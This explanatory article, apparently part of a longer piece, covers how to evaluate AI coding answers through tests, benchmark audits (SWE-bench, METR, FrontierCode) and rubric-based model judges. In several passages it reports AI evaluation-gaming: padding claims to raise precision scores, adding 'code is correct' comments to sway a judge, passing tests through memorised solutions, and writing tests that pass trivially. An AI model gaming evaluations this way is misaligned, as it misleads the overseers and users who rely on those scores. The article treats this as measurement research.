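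An assistant can game both methods. It can raise its claim precision by adding true but irrelevant remarks, and it can sway a whole-response judge by adding a comment that the code is correct. Removing comments before judging is a sensible precaution, since it lowered the judges' accuracy in *CodeJudgeBench* by only about one point on average. Other biases would remain, because Moon and colleagues found that judges were also more likely to accept incorrect programs when their variable names were longer.

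## What test runs and expert reviewers find in whole coding answers

A misleading comment can sway a judge that only reads the customer code, but it makes no difference when someone runs the code. Execution tests are therefore the usual substitute for a citation. For the customer request, an evaluator could write this one:

```python
def test_keeps_latest_record():
    table = pd.DataFrame({
        "email": ["ana@example.com", "ana@example.com"],
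        "city": ["Porto", "Lisbon"],
        "updated_at": ["2024-03-01", "2026-02-15"],
    })
    result = latest_customers(table)
    assert list(result["city"]) == ["Lisbon"]
```

The original customer code fails this test, and the repaired code passes.

But a program that returned only the last row of any table would also pass, and it would delete almost every customer from the real data. The evaluator can add a second customer to catch that mistake, and more tables to catch others. As with `is_leap`, though, some inputs will always remain untested.

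The test can also fail a correct program. It calls a function named `latest_customers`, but the user never specified that name. If the assistant names its function `remove_duplicates`, the test stops with an error even if the function keeps the right records. Both kinds of mistake are common in the tests that researchers use to rank coding models.

### From single functions to whole projects

Chern and colleagues tried FacTool's generated tests on HumanEval, a set of Python tasks from 2021. Each task gives the model a function's name, its arguments and a description of what it should do, which avoids the naming problem. The model writes the rest, and hidden tests check the result.

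SWE-bench (2023), the collection of GitHub issues that Kovács and colleagues adapted, draws on 12 open-source Python projects. A programmer originally fixed each issue with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge or send back. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch, a set of edits to that code. To succeed, the patch must pass all the tests taken from the original pull request, both those that failed on the old code and those that already passed.

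Some of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The set became a standard measure for new models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a harder successor. People wrote a list of requirements for each of its problems and checked that the tests were relevant and didn't fail at random.

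Expected results can also come from an existing program. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by the research organisations Epoch AI and METR, a model has to rebuild one of 25 programs without seeing the source code and match the original's output. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 56% of the tasks. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests, so a score based on the share of tests passed would make them look nearly finished. The original program also shows the right output in cases nobody thought to describe, but someone who wants their customer table cleaned up has no such program to compare with.

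### Patches that pass the tests but need more work

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compares test results with a review of the whole patch. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent couldn't see the tests, and METR threw out runs in which the agent had found the original solution online.

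The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed one run for each of 15 tasks by hand. None was ready to merge as submitted, although four had passed all the tests. The counts below were calculated from the percentages METR published.

| Problem in the patch | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed (4) |
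|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 8 of 9 that needed it | 3 |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other code quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 | 2 |

Every patch had at least three of these problems. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a patch mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had already passed the tests. That is about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken.

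One patch added a function for slicing text without cutting an emoji in half. It did exactly what the human version did, but the agent had written its own code for counting characters when the project already had a function for that, and had added unnecessary checks on the arguments. The patch also lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that it would take 15 minutes to repair.

In another task, the agent wrote a function that applies an operation to every element of a list. Its version returns the list and skips empty positions, while the human version usually returns nothing and processes every position. The request doesn't specify which behaviour is right, and no test covers either difference. Someone who knows what the user wanted has to decide, as with Ana's undated record.

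This is a small study of an old model with basic tools. If the true share of mergeable patches were as high as 20%, a sample of 15 could still contain none. METR's own staff reviewed the patches without the projects' maintainers, and they describe their estimates of repair time as very rough. Both projects are large and have strict standards, including for documentation, which may not matter to someone who needs a script to rename invoices.

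### What maintainers accepted

METR answered some of these objections in March 2026 with a larger study. Four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues and said whether they would merge each one or request changes. The patches came from five models, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the oldest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the newest. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

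To find out how strict or inconsistent the reviews were, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 points lower than the share of patches that passed the tests (standard error 2.7 points, 95% interval about 19 to 29.5). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. By these figures, maintainers rejected about 60% of the patches that passed, or a little over 40% after the adjustment, which METR summarizes as "roughly half".

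The interval doesn't account for the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. But even at 55%, the models' adjusted rate would rise only to about 41%, still well below the 58% that passed the tests.

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the reported issue even though they had passed every test. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches passed without working properly. Many Claude 4 Opus patches failed only on code quality, where earlier models would have failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5 had noticeably more trouble with code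 quality than the Claude models.

The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so their larger gaps could reflect either stricter project standards or a stricter reviewer.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after feedback, and the 47 human patches had already been merged once. A maintainer's comment such as "use the existing helper function" might have been enough to fix many of the models' rejected patches. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on, and they might have recognised some of the human patches.

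Other choices favoured the models. METR removed leftover debugging files from their patches and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The newest model in the study is now about a year old, so the rejection rates may not apply to current models. There is weak evidence that acceptance was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this gap shrinks and is no longer statistically significant when the analysis includes only models that were the best at their release.

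Live projects also reject many agent-written changes. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite an analysis of 456,000 pull requests by coding agents, of which projects accepted between 35% and 64%. These figures are harder to interpret than METR's because a person may have repaired a change before it was accepted, and a maintainer may reject a sound change that the project no longer needs.

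### Tests that reject correct code

METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid patches. It showed the maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found this mistake in one issue. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, found far more problems, partly because OpenAI looked where problems were likely.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. It chose those 138 because its model o3 didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Flawed problems are probably more common in this group than in the rest, since an unfair test can make a capable model fail repeatedly. The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

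At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. In 49 of the problems, the tests required details of the original solution that a correct patch didn't need. For example, one test for the code checker pylint imports a function named `get_annotation`, which is in the original solution but is never mentioned in the task. Any patch without a function of that name fails, even if it is otherwise correct.

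In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the task didn't describe. One task was based on a pull request for the mathematics library sympy that fixed three separate issues. The task describes only one, but the tests cover all three, so models often made the requested fix and still failed.

A model can still pass such tests if it saw the original solution during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had added an `edit_only` parameter around version 4.1. The tests required that parameter, but it wasn't in the task description. Passing them showed that the model had memorized part of Django's history, which is little help to a user with a new problem.

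In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes its audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, coding agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Unlike the 59.4%, this is a share of the whole public set, although it leaves out any flaws the filter missed.

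Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, more than twice the 4.1% that the agents found in their review.

The best models were already passing 80.3% of the tasks. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests probably explain some of those passes. In others, a model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the task left out.

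OpenAI has a stake in these findings, because its models' failures look less serious if the tests were unfair. But anyone can check the pylint and sympy cases, and both tests would be hard to defend.

### Grading whether a maintainer would merge the code

Gorinova and colleagues at the software company Tessl think the trouble comes from deriving tests from a single solution. The original pull request reflects one programmer's choice of functions and names. Testing other programs against it is fair only if the task specifies those choices, and real requests are rarely that precise. They cite a finding that 29.6% of patches passing SWE-bench's tests behaved differently from the original fix. Presumably some of those patches are wrong and others are reasonable alternatives, like the list function that skipped empty positions.

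They recommend tests that any valid solution would pass. For the customer request, an evaluator could check that every address in the original table appears exactly once in the result, in a row copied from the original, and that no other row for that address has a later date. The rows could be in any order, and if two records had the same date, either would do. The evaluator would still need a way to run programs with different function names.

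Even a fair test of behaviour misses duplicated code and poor design, as METR's reviewers found. Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, try to grade these too in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026). Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks. For each task, a maintainer decided which faults would stop them from merging a patch and which would only count against it. A patch with any merge-blocking fault scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted share of the remaining points.

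Ordinary tests check behaviour, and a language model grades qualities such as readability. FrontierCode also has some less usual checks:

- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original, unfixed code, where they should fail. A test that passes there can't have detected the bug.
- Limits on which files a patch may change, and by how much, catch unnecessary edits.
- When a correct patch uses different names from the reference solution, a language model can adapt the tests to fit. This would have helped with `get_annotation`.

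Each task's author checked the grading for gaps by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then writing a good solution that differed from the reference to see whether it would fail. In the first results, from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

One of the published tasks shows how demanding the maintainers can be. The model must add a function named `LOG_WARNING()` that prints warnings to standard error, and use it for every warning in the project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to standard error. The output is identical, but the patch fails because a later change to `LOG_WARNING()` would affect only the first line. A maintainer has good reason to object, but it is less clear that the patch should get no credit, since the task never mentions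 multi-line warnings. OpenAI's engineers might have considered a test for this too strict.

Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer errors than SWE-bench Pro. They apply this figure to wrong solutions that pass in one place and to all misclassified solutions in another, so it's unclear what it measures. Outsiders can't easily check which is right, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which tracks an updated version, takes its results from Cognition's own leaderboard. The updated version gives zero to runs in which an agent looked up the solution online.

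Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published on 27 October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more conditions that can block a patch. Many of these conditions cover things a careful programmer would work out, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% on the new version and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from 50.0% on version 1.1 to 23.9%, which at least suggests that the company didn't design the new tasks to favor it.

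The maintainers' reference solutions differ from the merged pull requests in 80% of the new tasks. Cognition says its audits often found subtle faults in the merged versions, and in one case an agent found a security hole in code a project had already merged. If such faults are typical, a merged patch is a doubtful standard for grading, whether evaluators derive tests from it or reviewers compare answers against it.

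### How far reviewers agree

The 68% acceptance rate for human patches is the closest METR's study comes to measuring agreement between maintainers. It is the share of already merged patches that today's maintainers would also accept, and a project's standards may have changed since the original merge. METR had two reviewers for scikit-learn but split the patches between them, so the study doesn't measure how often two maintainers would reach the same decision about the same patch.

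The disagreements were mostly about the final work needed before a patch could be merged. On average, the maintainers estimated that the human patches were about 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of the patches at 80% or higher. Even when METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still about half of their test scores.

Reviewers disagreed about code long before AI wrote it. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (2021) describes a change to the Qt software framework that one reviewer approved and another blocked because they thought it should cover more. The reviewers argued for five days without reaching agreement. A month later, the programmer abandoned the change and never submitted another to that project. Both reviewers could have been right about what the code did, since they disagreed about how much it should do.

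*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) found only two studies of agreement between reviewers, which suggest that experienced reviewers agree with one another more often. Clear criteria may also improve agreement. FrontierCode's maintainers had to say in advance which faults would block a patch, but each task reflects its own project's standards, and another maintainer might block a patch for different faults.

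Reviewers may also apply different standards when they know that a model wrote the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom said they trusted AI-written pull requests less at first. Before approving one, they said they relied more on their own reasoning than on tests or explanations, and they were more likely to hold back if they were still unsure. These are self-reports, and people may behave differently when they have many changes to review. Still, the survey is a good reason to hide from reviewers whether a model wrote the code, as METR did.

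### What review costs

Once a test exists, running it again takes little effort, while a reviewer has to read every new patch. FrontierCode has reviewers do their work at the start. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for the original 150, and the grading then runs without them.

Checking the tests also takes a lot of work. The engineers who selected SWE-bench Verified made about 5,100 separate reviews, but at least 82 flawed problems remained in the benchmark. The two later audits took at least 828 more reviews for SWE-bench Verified and 1,430 for SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI now uses agents for part of this work, and in the SWE-bench Pro audit the engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases.

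In everyday work, the people who receive the code have to check it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people. It also cites a finding that many AI-generated pull requests get no review. For those, the tests may be the only check before someone uses the code.

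## How to score a response that has no citable statements

An evaluator can test the code first and then have a person or a model judge whatever the tests don't cover. Several benchmarks from 2026 work this way, and their results suggest what the second step adds.

### Tests followed by a judge

*More with Less* (2026) compares two systems that translate scientific programs into parallel code. An initial test compiled and ran each translation and checked its output. A language model then examined 999 translations more closely and rejected 117 that had passed the initial test. Of these, 31 contained placeholders instead of a real implementation, and 28 had numerical errors. Jin and Chen found that models often reject correct code, so some of the 117 rejections may be wrong, but a person can confirm a placeholder at a glance.

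Tests miss more when the request is about how code is organised. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 70 refactoring tasks, which involve reorganising code without changing what it does. On tests alone, each model would have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks. Pass rates were about 15 to 40 percentage points lower on a list of mandatory written criteria, such as deleting the old copy of a function after moving it.

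Sometimes the user didn't need new code. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to let users of a charity app split a donation between organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built the feature and tested it thoroughly, with 267 tests passing. But the app could already split donations, and the agent had come across the code for it. An experienced engineer would have pointed this out and asked what the user was missing.

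### How rubric grading works

A rubric needs criteria, a grader and a rule for combining the verdicts. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The rubric for each paper, written with one of its authors, is a tree. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. Each requirement branches into smaller ones, down to criteria that an expert could check in less than 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these smallest criteria.

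The grader gives each one a 1 or a 0. Every larger requirement then gets the weighted average of its parts:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of part $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, which reflects importance and not difficulty. Suppose "the result contains the right customers" has two parts: one row per email address, with weight 1, and the latest row for each address, with weight 3. The original customer code satisfies only the first, so it gets 1/4.

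The grader uses different evidence for different criteria. To decide whether a result matches the paper, it gets the output of a fresh run but not the source code. A cheaper version of the benchmark skips the run and grades only whether the code looks right. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on that version and 24.4% on the full one, and the correlation between its results on the two was only 0.48. The cheaper version also requires less work from the agent, so the drop doesn't only reflect code that looked right but failed.

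HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, also has criteria with negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. An answer that earns 8 of 10 available points but loses 5 for dangerous advice ends up with 3. A serious mistake can therefore lower the score a lot, but enough good material elsewhere can still outweigh it.

### How closely model graders match experts

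Grading thousands of criteria by hand is slow, so most of these benchmarks use a model as the grader. The table compares model graders with human graders on four coding benchmarks, including *ProjDevBench* (2026), in which agents build whole projects.

| Benchmark | What the grader decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| PaperBench (Starace and colleagues) | Whether replications of five papers met each criterion | F1 of 0.83 (random guessing: 0.49) |
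| *ProjDevBench* | Whether a project broke an explicit requirement | 85% accuracy, κ = 0.71 |
| SWE Atlas (Raghavendra and colleagues) | 200 verdicts on criteria, by three models | κ = 0.78 to 0.88 |
| sudo L7 (Heiner and colleagues) | 293 verdicts on criteria, by three models | 85% to 86% (two engineers: 85%) |

Cohen's kappa, written κ, allows for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

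where $p_o$ is the share of verdicts on which the grader and the people agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The figures for *ProjDevBench* imply that chance alone would have produced about 49% agreement.

These numbers are encouraging, but the last row probably makes the model graders look better than they are. Whenever the three model graders agreed, both engineers saw that verdict before giving their own. The published comparison also leaves out GPT-6 Sol, which grades the sudo L7 leaderboard.

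Two graders can agree on most criteria and still disagree about which response is better. GPT-6 Astra matched an engineer on 86% of the criteria but chose the same response as the engineer in only 9 of 15 pairs, while a second engineer agreed with the first in 14. With so few pairs, Astra's true rate of agreement on the better response could be anywhere from 32% to 84%.

A larger comparison found similar results. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested how well 13 LLM judges could predict developers' preferences, and the best were only 6% to 18% above chance. In chats about code, the judges preferred longer explanations, while people preferred shorter ones. Models therefore seem more dependable when they answer a narrow question, such as whether a function still exists, than when they choose which response is better. This conclusion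 is tentative because the studies used different tasks.

Results on LLM grading in programming courses vary widely. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) cites one evaluation that found a high correlation between model and instructor grades, and a pilot with 191 students that found no significant correlation. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) reports that on two computer-science exams, after an instructor made an ordinary edit that conflicted with the rubric, the models' scores departed from the rubric while their written comments still followed it. A sensible comment is therefore weak evidence that the accompanying score is right.

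### When the rubric is at fault

A grader can apply a rubric perfectly and still pass a bad program if the rubric leaves something out. The task authors at Cognition try to cheat their own rubrics, and they also write four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out as they should (Lu and colleagues call this calibration). Heiner and colleagues run several agents on each task to see whether the rubric covers the kinds of response the agents give. Both precautions are sensible, but neither team reports how many gaps remained.

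A rubric can also require too much. Raghavendra and colleagues had three experts review every task and dropped any criterion that at least two of them considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. Some debatable criteria seem to have remained. One task asks why replies sent through an email service sometimes reach the wrong user. GPT-5.4 ran the application and reproduced the fault, but it failed the task because it hadn't also shown what happens when a reply matches no contact. Its answer might have satisfied someone who wanted to know why replies were reaching the wrong user.

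If criteria overlap, a response loses points twice for one mistake. A rubric for the customer request might contain both "keeps the latest record" and "drops the older records", and the original code would fail both for the same reason. This distorts a weighted average but doesn't affect a rule that fails a response for any essential fault.

Developers can tune models to a rubric. PaperBench and sudo L7 hide their rubrics from the agent, but hiding them probably helps less once a model has trained on many similar rubrics. Raghavendra and colleagues warn that future models may overfit to the vocabulary of their criteria.

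### A procedure in nine steps

The label after each step shows whether it rests mainly on evidence or on judgement.

1. Decide what the score means (judgement). It can measure whether the statements are true, whether the response fulfils the request, or whether the result is fit for use. A program might fulfil the customer request and still be unfit because it runs out of memory on the real table. The choice matters, since Zhang's judges changed rank when the standard for a complete answer changed.

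2. Sort the response into its parts (judgement). These may include general statements, statements about the user's files, code, the unstated claim that the code does what the user asked, and advice.

3. Check the citable statements against sources (evidence). Claim-by-claim checking suits this part, provided the evaluator uses documentation for the user's version of the library.

4. Split the request into requirements and run tests for them (part evidence, part inference). Splitting the reference helped Zhang's judges find omissions in factual answers, and the request is the nearest thing to a reference here. Gorinova and colleagues recommend declaring which behaviours the task requires and which are incidental to one solution. For the customer table, the order of the rows is incidental. The list should also include things a user takes for granted, such as not breaking a neighbouring feature.

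5. Judge the whole response for what remains, with the test results at hand (part evidence). The judge should answer specific questions, for example whether the agent left dead code behind or claimed a check it never ran. Pezeshkpour (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, found that giving a model executable checks as a tool raised its accuracy by up to 17 points. That was accuracy on tasks, however, so it's still unclear how much test results improve a judge's agreement with experts. If the judge thinks a test is unfair, a person should look at both.

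6. Record missing citations separately (judgement). Mark a citation "not applicable" where no source could exist, as with the claim that a new program does what the user asked. Count it as a fault where a source could exist, as with a security flaw that the response gives as a reason to upgrade. If missing links cost points in the main score, an assistant could raise that score by deleting its explanation. When the user has asked for sources, they become a requirement under step 4.

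7. Let the failure of an essential requirement cap the score (judgement). Several benchmarks have such a rule, which shows what their designers value but not that it makes scores more accurate.

8. Compare a sample of the scores with expert verdicts and report the error rate (evidence). Agreement varies too much between tasks for an evaluator to assume it.

9. Allow "cannot be determined" (judgement). Report the score as a range when a verdict depends on something nobody has established, and report how often this happens.

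A test for step 4 is of little use if a broken program can pass it. In one SWE Atlas task, GPT-5.4 wrote a test for a function that processes mail and expected the result to be 0. The test still passed when the researchers replaced the whole function with a line that always returned 0. An evaluator can catch such tests by running each one on a program with a known fault. Even a good set of tests has gaps. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) took model-written solutions that had passed one benchmark's tests and ran them on another site's tests, where 40% of the solutions to hard problems failed.

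When nobody can supply the expected results in advance, an evaluator can run the code and then have a model judge whether each output fits the specification for that input, as in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026). The model can still be wrong, but it judges an actual result instead of predicting what the code would do.

The cap in step 7 can be written as

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \min(q, c) & \text{if an essential requirement fails} \\ q & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

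where $q$ is the number of points the response earned and $c$ is the cap. FrontierCode uses a cap of zero. The danger is that one wrong verdict can now sink a good response, just as one false alarm could when a single unsupported claim failed a whole answer. The list of essentials should therefore be short, with tests deciding as many of them as possible.

### Checking the grader

A medical benchmark offers an example to follow for step 8. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians judged 159 responses without seeing one another's verdicts or the model grader's. Each physician's verdicts were compared with those of the other two, and a fourth physician decided the cases where those two disagreed. The researchers accepted the model grader if its macro-F1 was no lower than the lower quartile of the physicians' scores,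 or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' mean.

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so it penalizes graders that default to the more common verdict. Suppose responses meet 20 of 100 criteria. A grader that marks every criterion "not met" is right 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 is 0.44, the average of 0.89 for "not met" and 0 for "met".

A grader can pass the second half of the acceptance rule because the researchers collected too little data. A small sample produces a wide confidence interval, which is more likely to include the physicians' mean. For example, if experts disagree with the grader on 10 of 100 responses, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be from 6% to 17%. An evaluator should therefore fix the sample size beforehand.

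The sample should also come from the responses the evaluator is scoring. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, uses HealthBench's grading method and checks its graders against about 6,200 physician grades. Those grades are for HealthBench's own responses, and a grader could do worse on search summaries. For code, the report should count faulty programs that passed separately from working programs that failed, because one error may matter much more to a user than the other.

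### Both versions of the customer answer

For the request about duplicate customers, the score measures whether the response does what was asked. The evaluator runs each version on a table with Ana's two records and one record for a second customer, then adds a third, undated record for Ana and runs it again. Both versions come with three true sentences of explanation and no links. Another evaluator could reasonably choose different points from those below.

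| Criterion | How to check | Points | `keep="first"` | `keep="last"` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each address appears once, in a row from the original table (essential) | Test | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| When all records have dates, the latest one stays (essential) | Test | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| An undated record is treated as the user meant | Test and user | 1 | 0 | Cannot be determined |
| The code is clear, with nothing unnecessary | Judge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
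| The explanation is true | Documentation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total before the cap | | 10 | 5 | 9 to 10 |
| Score with a cap of 2 | | 10 | 2 | 9 to 10 |

Both versions scored 3/3 on claim precision. Without the cap, the original would still get half marks for a program that discards customers' newest records.

The original code keeps Ana's record from 2024, which is wrong whether or not an undated record counts as the latest. The repaired code keeps the undated record, which may be what the user wanted. The evaluator can ask the user or check the user's table. If every record has a date, this criterion doesn't apply and the repaired code gets full marks.

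The citation record is the same for both. The three sentences about pandas are missing links, although supporting pages exist. A link is not applicable to the claim that the program does what the user asked. A response with only the two repaired lines would have no explanation to check, so it would score 8 or 9 out of 9, whereas F1@K gave it zero.

### Advice that nobody can run

Suppose an online shop has two programmers and one large application. Checkout is slow on busy days, and the owner asks whether to split the application into separate services. An evaluator can't build both designs and run each for a year, but can still check much of the advice.

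One assistant recommends splitting an online shop's software into five services because, it says, checkout is slow when everything shares a server. It links to accurate documentation for every tool it mentions. But the shop's logs show that checkout spends most of its time waiting for an outside company to calculate tax, and splitting the software wouldn't shorten that wait. Addressing the cause of the delay is an essential requirement, and the advice fails it, so its score is capped however good the links are.

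Another assistant suggests keeping the single application and saving tax results for reuse. A third, which hasn't seen the logs, asks for timings before recommending anything. Both could be good answers, so the criteria must allow both. Heiner and colleagues show how to write such a criterion for a user who wants to acknowledge failed messages from partners so that the partners stop resending them. The grader's instructions are to "Judge the outcome, not the route," and a response passes if it ensures that no message is lost or warns the user that messages may disappear.

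Gorinova and colleagues use the term "invariants" for conditions that should hold across many different solutions, such as reusing code instead of duplicating it and keeping the dependencies between parts sound. For the shop, the evaluator might add that two people can maintain the system and that a failed service can't cause a customer's card to be charged twice.

Some of the advice will remain uncertain. Nobody can know yet whether orders will triple next year, and whether a simpler design is worth some lost flexibility is a matter of judgement. Two experienced engineers should assess that tradeoff separately, before they see a model's verdict. If they disagree, the evaluator should report both views, since an average would hide the disagreement.

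There is little evidence on how well this works for architecture. Only one of the 60 tasks in sudo L7 falls under architecture and analysis. SWE Atlas has more questions about architecture, but they are about how an existing system behaves, and the agent can usually run that system to find out.

### Opacity and cost

A verdict on a whole response can include the reasons behind it. The table for the customer answer shows which requirement failed and which test revealed it, which tells the user much more than a bare 2 out of 10. Heiner and colleagues require a reason for every verdict, with evidence from the files, the commands or the agent's log. Their grader has no information about which criteria are essential, so an evaluator can later apply a different scoring rule to the same verdicts.

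The judge's own verdicts are harder to inspect. The exam graders' scores did not match their comments, so it's safer to have ordinary software calculate the total from individual verdicts than to ask a model for a number. It also helps to make as little of the score as possible depend on the judge. In the customer example, one point out of ten does.

A stronger objection is that rubric grading takes a lot of time and money. Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks to write. With the rubric written, a model can grade a submission for about $66, while an expert needs tens of hours. A more expensive grader may be only slightly better. o1 cost $830 per paper and reached an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.83 for the $66 grader. Grading the code without running it cut the cost to about $10, but those scores predicted the full scores poorly.

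Few people need a rubric of that size. An evaluator comparing many assistants can write the customer tests once and reuse them for every answer. If only a pass or fail matters, the evaluator can run the tests first and stop as soon as an essential requirement fails, before paying for a judge. A user with a single answer can skip the scoring, run the code on a copy of the table, and look up a few customers who appeared more than once.
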